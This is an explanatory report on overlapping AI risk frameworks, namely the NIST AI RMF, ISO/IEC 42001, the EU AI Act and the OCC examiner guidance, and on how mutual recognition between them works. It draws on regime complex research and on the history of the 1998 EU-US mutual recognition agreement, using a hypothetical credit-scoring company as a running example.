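# Overlapping AI risk frameworks and mutual recognition

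## The frameworks, and the ways compliance with one can count for another

An AI risk framework sets out how an organisation should identify the harms an AI system could cause, judge how serious they are, and reduce them. Legislatures, standards bodies and sector regulators have all written such frameworks in recent years, and a company that builds or uses AI often has to deal with several at once. Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of partly overlapping rules on one subject with no agreed hierarchy among them. To spare companies from doing the same work twice, governments sometimes let compliance with one framework count, wholly or in part, towards another. This recognition saves money, but its effect on safety work is harder to tell. Some risks may be covered by neither framework, companies may pick the easiest rule or assessor, or the requirements may become more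 alike.

Take a hypothetical company that builds a credit-scoring system and sells the same software to banks in Germany and in the United States. Its compliance staff have to reckon with at least these documents:

- the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), a binding regulation that puts credit scoring on a list of high-risk uses;
- ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, against which the company can obtain a certificate if its customers want one;
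- the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency for measurement and standards, which companies may follow or ignore;
- the guidance that US bank examiners use when they look at AI in a bank, including AI that the bank has bought from a supplier;
- US state laws on AI, which differ from state to state and change quickly, alongside older law on data protection and fair lending.

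*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Montreal research centre CEIMIA, describes firms that do not know which standards to follow, whether subnational rules apply to them, or which assessor to hire. It points to datasets of more than 200 US state and federal laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 AI-related standards. People who write new rules face a trade-off, because a distinct rule may improve on existing ones but adds to their number, while copying a rule avoids adding another distinct one but entrenches whatever is copied. The AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework will very likely affect a credit-scoring company, though most of the 1,400 standards never will.

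### The three main frameworks

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares the three frameworks by legal status, by what they govern and by what they mean by risk. The comparison is a useful starting point, but it is one practitioner's reading of the documents, and Dhiman has not tested the paper's proposed unified scheme in the field.

NIST released version 1.0 of its framework on 26 January 2023, after several public drafts and workshops. On the page *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST says the framework is meant for voluntary use. Nobody certifies compliance, so an organisation that claims to follow it is vouching for itself. The guidance is divided into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and the culture around risk. Map covers where a system will be used and what could go wrong there. Measure covers tests and metrics for those risks. Manage covers which risks to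 treat first, how to treat them, and how to monitor the system once it is in use. A companion profile for generative AI, released in July 2024, adds twelve risk areas and more than 200 suggested actions.

NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. *Framing Risk* (2023) states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so each organisation decides how much risk to accept, within any limits set by law or its industry. NIST writes that development and deployment should cease where a system presents unacceptable risk. But where no outside rule defines "unacceptable", the organisation does, so two banks could apply the framework faithfully to the same credit model and one could withdraw it while the other keeps it running. NIST also acknowledges that experts have not agreed on robust, verifiable ways to measure AI risk.

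NIST is revising the framework and had not published a new version by early December 2026. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as NIST records in the online edition of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). It is unclear whether the revision will go much beyond those deletions. US federal agencies have called AI "super intelligence" since an executive order of September 2026, but NIST's topic page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified on 30 September 2026, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. A legislature that accepts compliance with "the NIST framework" will at some point have to decide which version it means.

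ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard, which means it covers how an organisation runs its processes rather than how a given product performs. Its structure is similar to that of ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. It sets out a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting, and requires top management involvement, internal audits and extensive documentation. An annex lists 38 controls (specific safeguards and procedures) under nine objectives. The organisation records which controls it uses in a Statement of Applicability, which a certifier audits. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a lighter surveillance audit each year.

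The standard requires the organisation to assess its own risks and, where a system could seriously affect individuals, groups or society, the impact on them. It does not list forbidden or high-risk uses, so any such list has to come from context, contracts or the law. A bank can therefore learn from a certificate that the credit-scoring company has a working procedure for, say, handling its data and reviewing its models, but it learns little about how the particular model on offer treats applicants.

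The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to the law firm Cooley, it reaches providers, deployers, importers and distributors of AI systems wherever they are based, if they place AI on the EU market. The purpose that the provider intends for a system decides which duties apply. The Act bans a few practices outright, attaches most of its duties to high-risk uses, requires some transparency for a further group, and leaves everything else largely alone. Credit scoring belongs to the high-risk uses in Annex III, along with uses in hiring, education and law enforcement. The provider of such a system must:

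- run a risk-management process and control the quality of the data;
- keep technical documentation and logs;
- design the system so that people can oversee it;
- reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- put the system through a conformity assessment before selling it, and monitor it afterwards.

Fines under the EU AI Act go up to 7% of worldwide turnover. General-purpose AI models, the large models on which many products run, are subject to separate requirements that depend on their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025).

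The credit-scoring company does not have to do all this yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the high-risk duties. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected. According to Dhiman, the postponed duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems of this kind and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that EU law already regulates.

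These ideas of risk can give three different verdicts on one system. Suppose the credit model passes every bias test the company's staff can devise, and a loan officer reviews each refusal. An assessment based on NIST's framework might then rate the remaining risk as modest. An ISO auditor would check whether the company has a sound process for reaching that rating. Under the AI Act, the model is still high-risk because credit scoring is on the Act's list. Dhiman advises recording all three verdicts and never letting a favourable internal measurement replace the legal one. Critics see the list as a weakness because it takes little account of how much harm a system does in its actual setting. That is a fair complaint, but the fixed list also prevents providers from using favourable measurements to avoid their duties.

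### What sector regulators add

Sector regulators mostly treat AI as part of what they already inspect. On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. In it, the OCC says AI can raise the credit, compliance or operational risk that a bank already manages, and tells examiners not to treat it as a separate category of risk. Banks need not define a separate risk appetite for AI.

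The OCC gives much more weight to the consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank has handed to the system and how closely people watch it than to technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may need more control than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. One of the framework's sixteen components covers third parties and vendors, and a supplier of credit scores would fall under it. The framework is a guide for examiners, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that it sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

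The OCC applies an earlier bulletin on model risk to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and intends the November framework mainly for generative and agentic models. A conventional statistical credit score falls under the earlier bulletin. If the credit-scoring company rebuilds its product around a language model, the same bank's examiners may apply the November framework instead.

### Conformity assessment, accreditation and certification

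Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection, audit or certification that shows whether a product, system or organisation meets a requirement. It takes place before a product reaches the market. Authorities' checks on goods already on sale are called market surveillance.

The amount of outside scrutiny varies a great deal. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016), an OECD working paper, describes EU product law as a mixture of self-declaration and outside certification. For many goods, the manufacturer may declare conformity with EU requirements itself and apply the CE mark, which signals that conformity, as long as it keeps a technical file ready for the authorities. For some higher-risk goods, it must first obtain a certificate from a notified body, which is a conformity assessment body that a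 member state has designated. The AI Act builds on this system, and Dhiman reports criticism that the Act relies heavily on self-assessment.

Certification is a conformity assessment body's written confirmation that a requirement is met. In accreditation, an accreditation body confirms that the certifier or laboratory is itself competent. When the credit-scoring company wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it goes to a certifier that has already satisfied an accreditor.

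The company under assessment normally chooses and pays the certifier, which gives certifiers a commercial reason to be lenient. Accreditation is the main check on this. EU rules from 2008 make accreditation a not-for-profit activity and limit each member state to a single accreditation body, so that accreditors do not compete for customers. Certifiers do compete, across the whole EU internal market. Correia de Brito and colleagues argue that this does not lead to a race to the bottom, because every certifier must first prove a high level of competence. Their argument rests on the system's design and holds only if accreditors notice lenient certifiers and act, since a competent certifier can still be lenient. The United States permits more than one accreditation body, subject to peer review and a common family of ISO standards.

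### The ladder of recognition

How much of the company's work for one framework counts toward another depends on what whoever runs the other framework has agreed to accept. There are four levels, ranging from no legal effect to market access based on compliance with foreign rules. The top two levels and their definitions come from trade policy.

The most basic way to link two frameworks is a crosswalk, a table that matches the provisions of one to those of the other. Microsoft, for example, supplied one from the NIST framework to ISO/IEC 42001. NIST hosts a collection of crosswalks, with contributions from Singapore, Japan, Korea and several industry bodies. In *Crosswalk Documents*, NIST warns that a listing does not imply endorsement, or that either document covers the whole of the other. NIST staff check that a submission reflects the NIST framework accurately, maps to a freely available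 resource, and contains no advertising. A crosswalk can save a compliance department a lot of reading, but regulators don't have to take it into account.

The next step is one-way recognition, in which a law or regulator accepts compliance with another framework without asking for the same in return. For example, Colorado's 2024 AI law, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026, treated adherence to the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, a ground on which a defendant can escape liability.

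Trade has a similar arrangement, the equivalence agreement. Correia de Brito and colleagues define it as an agreement in which the importing country recognises the exporting country's objectives and conformity assessment for a product as equivalent, though not necessarily identical, to its own. The importing country keeps its discretion and may decide case by case. EU law gives a similar status to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU cites in its Official Journal. A product that follows one has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities take it to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

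The third step, the mutual recognition agreement (MRA), is narrower than its name suggests. Each side accepts the other's assessment bodies as competent to test against the importing side's rules. Under the 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, for example, an American laboratory can certify telecommunications equipment to EU requirements. Correia de Brito and colleagues specify that an MRA recognizes the technical competence of designated bodies in the exporting country and their knowledge of the importing country's requirements and procedures.

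An ordinary MRA leaves both sides' rules unchanged. Correia de Brito and colleagues write that the importing country "neither gives up nor adapts" its objectives for safety, health, the environment or consumers, and it also keeps its technical requirements and assessment procedures. The exporter avoids a second round of testing, the associated delay, and the risk of rejection over a small difference in method, but still has to build the product to two sets of rules. Correia de Brito and colleagues attribute most of the cost of regulatory trade barriers to such differences between rules, and give this as one reason why studies find that MRAs have a positive but rather weak effect on trade. They counted more than 130 of these agreements, most often for telecommunications equipment, electronics and the manufacture of medicines. Governments seldom report how the agreements work in practice, so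 a signed agreement is poor evidence that anyone uses it.

In an "enhanced" mutual recognition agreement, the partners align their rules first, so most of the differences are gone before recognition begins. The EU concludes such agreements with candidate and neighbouring countries that adopt its product law.

An ordinary MRA would currently cover little in AI. Governmental MRAs cover products that must undergo some form of third-party assessment before sale. The NIST framework has no assessors, ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary, and providers do much of the assessment under the AI Act themselves. If the EU and the United States signed an MRA for credit scoring, the company could have an American body examine its system against the AI Act, but it would still have to meet every article that applies to it now. Private arrangements are easier to find. Certifiers and accreditation bodies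 have long recognised one another's work across borders through their own networks. This recognition can help a certificate gain commercial acceptance abroad, but it does not bind governments.

Mutual recognition of rules, the top step, means that each side accepts goods made to the other's rules as good enough for its own market. Correia de Brito and colleagues know of only two examples, the EU internal market and the Trans-Tasman Mutual Recognition Arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Where the internal market has no common EU rules, a producer who lawfully sells a good in one member state may in principle sell it in the others, subject to exceptions that a state has to justify. Under the Trans-Tasman arrangement, which borrows this idea, a manufacturer in Auckland can make a product to New Zealand's rules and sell it in Sydney without meeting the Australian ones, unless the product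 is on a list of exceptions. In the EU, the Court of Justice may have to decide whether another state's rules protect people equally well, whereas Australia and New Zealand mostly assume that each other's rules do.

Neither scheme relies on mutual recognition alone. For machinery, toys, medical devices and other large sectors, the EU first sets common safety objectives in law, which the Commission and the Court enforce. Australia and New Zealand harmonise some laws, share a food safety agency, and have had a close economic agreement since 1983. The paper expresses doubt that many other countries could create the same conditions. The AI Act is a set of common rules. The credit-scoring company needs only one assessment to sell in Germany and then in Poland because both countries apply the same regulation, so neither has to accept compliance with a separate AI law of the other's.

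A draft assessment by the Australian Productivity Commission, which Correia de Brito and colleagues reproduce, found that even the Trans-Tasman scheme, though generally working well, was not always applied by regulators and had a growing list of permanent exceptions. The Commission was also concerned about "shopping and hopping" in the recognition of occupations, where people register in the place with the lightest requirements and then use that registration to work elsewhere.

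### Gap, forum shopping and convergence

A gap exists when no applicable rule requires anyone to address a risk, or when a duty is treated as met on evidence that does not bear on it. Differences in wording between two frameworks do not establish a gap. To show the first kind, an investigator must name a risk, check every applicable rule and find that none requires anyone to address it. To show the second, the investigator starts from a duty and examines what the authority accepted as proof. Suppose the credit-scoring company offered its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to show that the model's training data meet the AI Act's requirements, and an authority accepted it. That would be a gap, because the auditor examined the company's procedures and may never have looked at the data.

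Forum shopping means choosing the rule-maker, jurisdiction or assessor whose terms suit the chooser best. Faveri and colleagues say that one purpose of making rules consistent across countries is to avoid "regulatory venue shopping". Opportunities for it are everywhere in this field because certifiers compete and companies can move, so opportunity alone is not evidence that it happens. The evidence is a choice that follows the terms on offer, such as when a company changes its certifier after a critical audit, business drifts towards the certifiers with the highest pass rates, or a professional registers in the easiest state first. A company that hires the nearest certifier to save on travel is not forum shopping in this sense. Forum shopping does not always lower standards, since a supplier that wants to impress cautious banks may look for the strictest auditor it can find.

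Convergence means that requirements become more alike, so identifying it requires a comparison over time. Two frameworks that resembled each other from the start have not converged. Dhiman finds that the documents of the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework broadly agree on five things: attention to the whole life of a system, risk management as the central activity, documentation and transparency, human oversight, and responsibility for suppliers. If tests and practice also converged, assessors would run the same test with the same pass mark, and a credit model that failed in Frankfurt would also fail in Chicago. Given what NIST admits about the state of measurement, documents will probably converge well before tests do. Practice can also differ where the documents agree. Two frameworks may both require human oversight in nearly the same words, while one bank has a loan officer read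 every refusal and another has somebody glance at a monthly summary.

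## What research on overlapping international rules predicts

Political scientists long studied international agreements one at a time, as if each were negotiated with no earlier rules in place. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), Raustiala and Victor argued that there were now too many agreements for this approach, because new rules so often overlap with existing ones. They developed the argument by studying the ownership of plant genes, and other researchers have since applied it to refugees, nuclear weapons, climate change and AI.

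### How five sets of rules came to cover plant genes

For most of history, anyone could take home a cutting or a handful of seeds, and nobody owned the genes inside. Raustiala and Victor distinguish "raw" genetic resources, such as a wild flower with an undiscovered gene that could cure cancer, from "worked" ones, such as the drug a company makes from it. Once plant breeding became a business, and especially after genetic engineering arrived in the 1970s, companies wanted property rights over worked resources. Developing countries, which have many of the raw ones, at first opposed ownership of any kind and later claimed it for themselves. The rules grew up in five places:

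- UPOV, a convention of 1961, gives plant breeders a right to stop others from copying their new varieties.
- The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a UN agency, adopted a non-binding undertaking in 1983 that declared all plant genetic resources, worked ones included, a common heritage of mankind.
- CGIAR, a network of crop research centres, kept gene banks that were open to everyone.
- The Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992 recognised states' control over their own genetic resources and told members to share the benefits with the countries of origin.
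- TRIPs, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property of 1994, requires members to protect plant varieties with patents or with an effective system of their own.

Many governments belonged to several of these bodies but sent different people to each. Agriculture ministries dominated the FAO, environment ministries dominated the biodiversity convention, and trade negotiators and patent lawyers dominated TRIPs. Environment ministries debated how to redistribute the profits from plant genes, while the same governments' trade ministries had barely begun to review the patent rules that produced them.

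Raustiala and Victor coined the term "regime complex" for "partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions", in which a decision in one forum does not automatically bind the others or override their decisions. The trade agreement had far more political weight than the biodiversity convention, but the two had equal rank in international law.

"The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources" describes four ways in which a set of overlapping agreements develops differently from a single treaty. One is path dependence, meaning that rules already in force limit what negotiators can write next. The TRIPs negotiators had to deal with breeders' rights, patents and the FAO's common heritage declaration. They could not agree on one approach, so they let each country choose between patents and a system of its own. By contrast, the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had no earlier rules on ozone-depleting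 chemicals to work around, and they wrote precise limits with clear timetables.

The research also predicts forum shopping, in which states take their demands to the forum most likely to accept them. Developing countries took their demands for redistribution to the FAO, which was open to all states and where they held a majority. The United States took its demands for stronger intellectual property to the trade talks, where it could offer access to its market in return. Each side got much, but not all, of the text it wanted in the forum it had picked, and the two texts partly contradicted each other.

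Such contradictions tend to last longest where two regimes meet, at what Raustiala and Victor call the "joints". When FAO members disagreed over the organization's undertaking, they reinterpreted it in 1989 and again in 1991. Nobody had the same power over a conflict between the FAO and the biodiversity convention. Negotiators try to prevent these conflicts with savings clauses, which state that a new treaty leaves obligations under an older one intact. Lawyers disagree about how well these clauses work. Occasionally governments create a contradiction on purpose to force the other forum to reopen the question, which Raustiala and Victor call strategic inconsistency.

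Finally, negotiators who face a deadline often adopt broad wording and leave its meaning to whoever has to apply it. The TRIPs review of the plant provisions was due in 1998 but had hardly begun by the end of 2003. This process can take years. For its gene banks, CGIAR first ignored the biodiversity convention's rules on access, or tried to separate samples collected before 1992 from later ones. But a modern crop variety descends from dozens of strains, and nobody could work out how much of an improvement belonged to which country. After about ten years, governments negotiated a new FAO treaty with a shared pool of 35 food crops and 29 feed crops. Companies that sell products based on the pool pay part of their profits into a conservation fund.

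Raustiala and Victor present these mechanisms as conjectures, explored in one unusually complex case. They attribute the general move towards ownership to the rising value of plant genes. Overlap explains how the rules developed and why they contradicted one another for so long. The case shows forum shopping by governments most clearly. The documents also converged on ownership while practice still varied. The EU, for instance, granted breeders' rights but excluded plant varieties from patents. Something close to a gap remained for farmers whose communities had improved crops over generations, because patent law requires an identifiable inventor.

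### Missing hierarchy, deference and division of labour

*The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Raustiala, 2018) reviews fifteen years of research and treats the lack of a hierarchy among international rules as the feature that matters most. Rules also overlap within a country, but a court, a legislature or an election can usually settle which one prevails. Internationally, even a claim to supremacy can be challenged. For example, the UN Charter contains a claim to priority over other treaties, but the EU's Court of Justice insists that EU law and human rights obligations come first.

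A government that dislikes an obligation can move its efforts to another body and point out that it is complying with that body's rules. Institutions can blame each other when a problem goes unsolved, and some goals fall outside every institution's mandate. Scholars disagree about who gains. Keeping up with many forums takes lawyers and money, which favours powerful states and wealthy organisations, but activists and international officials have also learned to use the additional forums. Alter and Raustiala also list advantages, including room to experiment and to make partial progress when no general agreement is possible. They concede that researchers have done much more to map regime complexes than to demonstrate their effects.

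Henning and Pratt (2021), in *Hierarchy and Differentiation in International Regime Complexes*, try to explain why some overlapping institutions work well together. They drop the requirement that a regime complex has no hierarchy, and instead measure hierarchy and differentiation. They define hierarchy as the extent to which institutions accept another's right to set the rules. It can develop without any treaty that ranks them, as when the UN Security Council accepted counterterrorism rules set by the Financial Action Task Force. Differentiation is the extent to which institutions do different jobs. If two bodies do the same job, a dissatisfied government can replace one with the other.

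| Do institutions defer to a leading body? | Do they do different jobs? | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Financial regulation | Little conflict or forum shopping, most compliance |
| Yes | No | Peacekeeping | Some conflict, held in check by the leading body |
| No | Yes | Climate change | Little forum shopping, middling compliance, many new bodies |
| No | No | Biodiversity, including plant genes | Most conflict and forum shopping, least compliance |

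In financial regulation, separate committees deal with banks, securities and accounting, and the Financial Stability Board arbitrates where their work overlaps. Emerging economies are unhappy with how little influence they have there but have not promoted rival bodies. In peacekeeping, the African Union and the UN do similar work and have quarrelled over Libya and Mali, but regional organisations need the UN's money and want its legal approval.

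Seven companion studies mostly support these expectations, but they are weak evidence of cause and effect. Henning and Pratt note that species loss, which they take as a sign of weak rules, could also reflect the United States' refusal to join the biodiversity convention. The classification also depends on the scope a researcher chooses. Two of the studies found digital governance moving in different directions, because one looked at a wider subject over a shorter period. And a high compliance score does not mean that the rules are good, since institutions that all defer to a poor rule will spread it effectively.

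The three accounts partly agree on forum shopping. Raustiala and Victor expect it wherever several forums are available, and Alter and Raustiala expect it to increase as forums multiply. Henning and Pratt expect it mainly where the forums are substitutes and none has the authority to stop it. Their condition matters for AI because counting overlapping frameworks would overstate the risk of forum shopping if most of them serve different purposes.

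These scholars' expectations about gaps are less developed. Alter and Raustiala expect some goals to fall outside every mandate, with nobody clearly accountable for them. Raustiala and Victor's work also suggests that some duties will exist on paper for years before anyone decides what they require. Henning and Pratt say little about gaps. A strict division of labour prevents conflict, but it could also leave a risk unaddressed because every specialist considers it somebody else's job.

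The studies differ most on convergence. Raustiala and Victor expect the wording of rules to move closer when a contradiction becomes too awkward to ignore, often through phrases loose enough to cover different practices. Alter and Raustiala expect continuing instability, since any settlement in one forum can be undone in another. Henning and Pratt expect lasting harmonisation where weaker institutions follow a leading one. Where institutions specialise, their rules can stay different without interfering with each other.

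### One body for AI, or many

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drew lessons for AI from the history of trade and environmental treaties. A central body has authority that separate bodies lack. Environmental negotiators, for example, avoid trade measures because they fear conflict with the World Trade Organization. Without such authority, one treaty can cause harm that another is responsible for addressing. The Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-depleting substances with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to amend it. Attending a single body's meetings also costs less, which matters to civil society groups that cannot send people to every meeting.

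One argument against a central body is that large groups negotiate slowly. In 1947, 19 countries negotiated a tariff cut in 8 months, while the trade round that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months. A large body must also often choose between many members and strict commitments. For instance, negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Companies might also find it easier to capture one institution than ten, although Cihon and colleagues note that only powerful actors have the resources to participate in all ten. They conclude that design matters more than the number of bodies, and that a badly designed central institution could be worse than fragmentation because it would block better ones.

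*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* leaves open whether forum shopping would harm AI governance. Campaigners for a ban on landmines left a slow forum for a new one and obtained a treaty, but the same move can also produce a weak agreement that nobody implements. The paper recommends monitoring whether the rules of different bodies contradict each other, whether the bodies coordinate, and whether they fill gaps without being told to.

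In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) describe AI governance as a weak regime complex, in which institutions have some links but mostly work separately. They reject a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency because AI has no physical bottleneck like the scarce materials that nuclear inspectors can control. Governments also disagree about which AI harms matter, whereas the danger of nuclear weapons was widely accepted. They would rather have existing institutions share information, agree on common aims and set up procedures for resolving conflicts, with the OECD providing expert guidance for now.

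Roberts and colleagues' main precedent is climate policy, which turned to local governments and companies after the 2009 Copenhagen summit failed. Henning and Pratt judge the results of that arrangement patchy and too small to keep warming below 2 degrees, which makes it an awkward precedent. Roberts and colleagues also give examples of how agreements on paper can achieve little. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had worked with the organisation on its policy tools by early 2023. The G20 countries all endorse fairness in AI, but the principle is loose enough for the EU to ban uses of facial recognition that China permits.

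Since 2025, some commentators have argued for accepting fragmentation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* describes 2025 as the year when hope for global coherence gave way to incompatible rules in the EU, China, US states and dozens of other places. It argues that the decisions that matter are made in the banks, laboratories, hospitals and city governments that use AI. Sector regulators such as the OCC already work roughly this way, and Henning and Pratt's reasoning gives the argument some support, since a bank examiner and a medical regulator are poor substitutes for each other. But this approach protects people only where a competent regulator exists for the use in question.

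United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares companies to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking further along the coast. It divides AI rules into international frameworks, national rules and industry standards, and predicts that companies will profit from the gaps between them. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder view from a discussion among specialists, who agreed that fragmentation can cause difficulties unless somebody deliberately maps and coordinates the rules. This view is compatible with giving up on a single global body.

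Much of the disagreement is about whether order will arise without a coordinator. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) cites a 2025 study that coded more than a hundred AI institutions and found them nonhierarchical, concentrated in Europe and only weakly specialised by function. That puts AI in the last row of the table, with biodiversity. Henning and Pratt expect complexes of this type to be unstable. Given enough time, institutions should either specialise or start to defer to a stronger one, unless governments prefer to keep them competing. It is uncertain how long this would take, and AI systems change much faster than treaties.

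### How well the theory fits AI risk frameworks

Researchers now commonly apply the theory to AI. Geith (2026), in *The AI governance regime complex*, includes both state and non-state actors, and *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) finds clear applications, particularly at the global level. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) finds that the theory describes commercial AI reasonably well, with the AI Act, the NIST framework and technical standards as overlapping parts, but that artificial general intelligence is partly a separate sphere with a different logic. The credit-scoring company from the previous section falls under commercial AI. Even in commercial AI, the frameworks differ in three ways from the treaties for which Raustiala and Victor developed the theory.

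Domestic law has a hierarchy. In Germany, for example, the AI Act takes precedence over a voluntary standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. In the United States, Congress and the courts can decide whether a state's AI law survives a conflict with federal law. The description of rules without a hierarchy therefore fits the relation between EU and US rules, or between two voluntary frameworks, much better than it fits rules inside one legal system. Overlap within a country can still be expensive and confusing, but some authority has the power to end it.

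Private standards cause less difficulty, because Alter and Raustiala and Henning and Pratt all allow private institutions into a regime complex. However, the people who write private standards have different motives. Companies have a large part in AI standards, and Roberts and colleagues warn that companies have the least to gain from strict protections. They also say that overlapping work at ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission, the engineers' association IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union lets companies forum shop, but they give no example of a company that chose a standard because it was more lenient.

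The largest difference is who chooses. Governments in the plant case chose where to write rules, and Henning and Pratt explicitly leave firms out of their definition of a regime complex. An AI company may lobby over the rules, but it also chooses which market to enter, which voluntary standard to follow and which certifier to hire. It can change certifiers with one contract, which is easier than assembling the coalition of states needed to move an issue between treaty bodies.

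In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model how companies respond when a government regulates a technology within its borders. Companies can comply, withdraw from the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity abroad while still serving local customers. Google, for example, scanned books in the United States, where fair use protected it, and showed the results to readers in Europe. AI companies could likewise train models outside the EU, since it is unsettled whether EU copyright law covers training abroad. The government can tolerate such moves or extend its law to activity abroad.

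Lancieri and colleagues see four possible results when several governments and companies play this game: separate local regimes that coexist peacefully, international harmonisation, the worldwide spread of one jurisdiction's rules, or fragmentation. For AI they expect mostly fragmentation with occasional cooperation, because governments consider the technology too important to let others set the rules. They also warn that companies could play governments off against each other until the rules weaken. But they consider evasion fairly rare, because companies know that governments can respond. The credit-scoring company, for instance, could not avoid the AI Act by moving its developers out of the EU, because the Act reaches beyond the EU's borders.

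The model covers the choice between jurisdictions, but not certifiers or laws that accept compliance with another framework. Henning and Pratt's idea of deference is more useful here, although they wrote about international institutions. A legislature that accepts compliance with one named framework defers to it, and companies then have little to choose between. If the legislature accepts any of several frameworks, as Colorado's repealed law did with NIST's and ISO/IEC 42001, companies can substitute one for another. By Henning and Pratt's reasoning, some will then pick the least demanding. Both kinds of recognition also make the documents more likely to converge, since there is more reason to copy a framework that has legal effect. Recognition does much less to close gaps, because a legislature can defer to a framework without checking that it covers the same risks as the law.

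## The 1998 mutual recognition agreement between the EU and the United States

In May 1998 the EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement (MRA) meant to spare exporters in six sectors a second round of testing. It was the first large agreement of its kind, and other governments soon copied its legal form and some of its sectors. Correia de Brito and colleagues, who used it as a case study for the OECD, found that three of the six sectors had come into operation and that two of those still worked in 2016. The reasons some sectors worked and others failed are relevant to AI because the AI Act allows for similar agreements.

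The idea came from American worries about Europe's internal market. In the late 1980s the EU began to remove regulatory barriers between its member states, and American companies feared that these barriers would keep costing them money but not their European competitors. Harmonising European and American rules was not feasible, so trade officials looked for a way to cut the cost of testing without changing the rules. From 1995, chief executives from both sides lobbied for an agreement through the Trans-Atlantic Business Dialogue. Estimates of the savings ran to more than $1.5 billion, and some American companies hoped that the agreement would also push their own regulators to simplify procedures at home. Those regulators had little part in the early talks.

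### What the two sides agreed

The framework text of the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* sets out how a conformity assessment body is added to a list of recognised bodies. Suppose a French laboratory wants to test modems for the American market. A European authority first designates the laboratory, and the EU sends the laboratory's name to the United States, which has 60 days to confirm or object. An objection must rest on documented evidence about the laboratory's competence or compliance. If the two sides disagree, a joint committee, which decides unanimously, can have someone verify the laboratory. Once the laboratory is on the list, the United States must accept its results, and the European authority must keep auditing it.

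The laboratory tests products against American rules. Under Article 4, the agreement "shall not be construed to entail mutual acceptance of standards or technical regulations". Article 15 leaves each side free to choose its own level of protection, and each side's regulators can still recall or ban a product they consider unsafe. Article 16 allows a side to suspend an annex if it loses market access because the other side has not met its obligations. But regulators had to trust a foreign laboratory that a foreign authority had chosen and continued to supervise.

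Six annexes applied this procedure to particular sectors. The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) has 16 pages on telecoms equipment and 65 on medical devices, which suggests that medical devices were more difficult. Each annex had a transition period in which the two sides were to build confidence in each other's assessors. The periods were longer for complicated sectors, and probably also where regulators were reluctant.

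| Annex | Planned transition | Result under the 1998 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | 24 months | In operation from December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | 24 months | In operation from December 2000 |
| Recreational craft | 18 months | In operation from June 2000 to 2006 |
| Electrical safety | 24 months | Never in operation |
| Medical devices | 3 years, later extended by 2 | Never in operation |
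| Drug-manufacturing inspections | 3 years | Never in operation |

### The annexes that came into operation

Telecoms equipment and electromagnetic compatibility (EMC, or whether electrical devices interfere with one another) caused the least trouble. By June 2001 the United States had designated 23 bodies for telecoms and 43 for EMC. Telecoms equipment from different makers has to work together, so manufacturers increasingly built it to international standards. Laboratories that already knew those standards had less to learn about the other side's requirements.

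Reforms in Europe soon removed much of the need for these two annexes. In 1998 the EU relaxed its telecoms rules so that manufacturers could declare compliance themselves, and in 2004 it dropped compulsory outside certification for EMC as well. American manufacturers therefore no longer needed an American body to certify their products for Europe. The EMC annex remained useful to European exporters because the United States still required outside certification.

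Recreational craft had the opposite imbalance. The EU required a certificate from a notified body, while the US Coast Guard let builders certify their own boats. American builders could therefore have saved money by hiring an American body to test against EU rules. According to Correia de Brito and colleagues, few wanted to, because they had long-standing arrangements with European bodies that knew their boats. Only one American testing company, UL, applied for designation, and by 2012 the list contained no American body.

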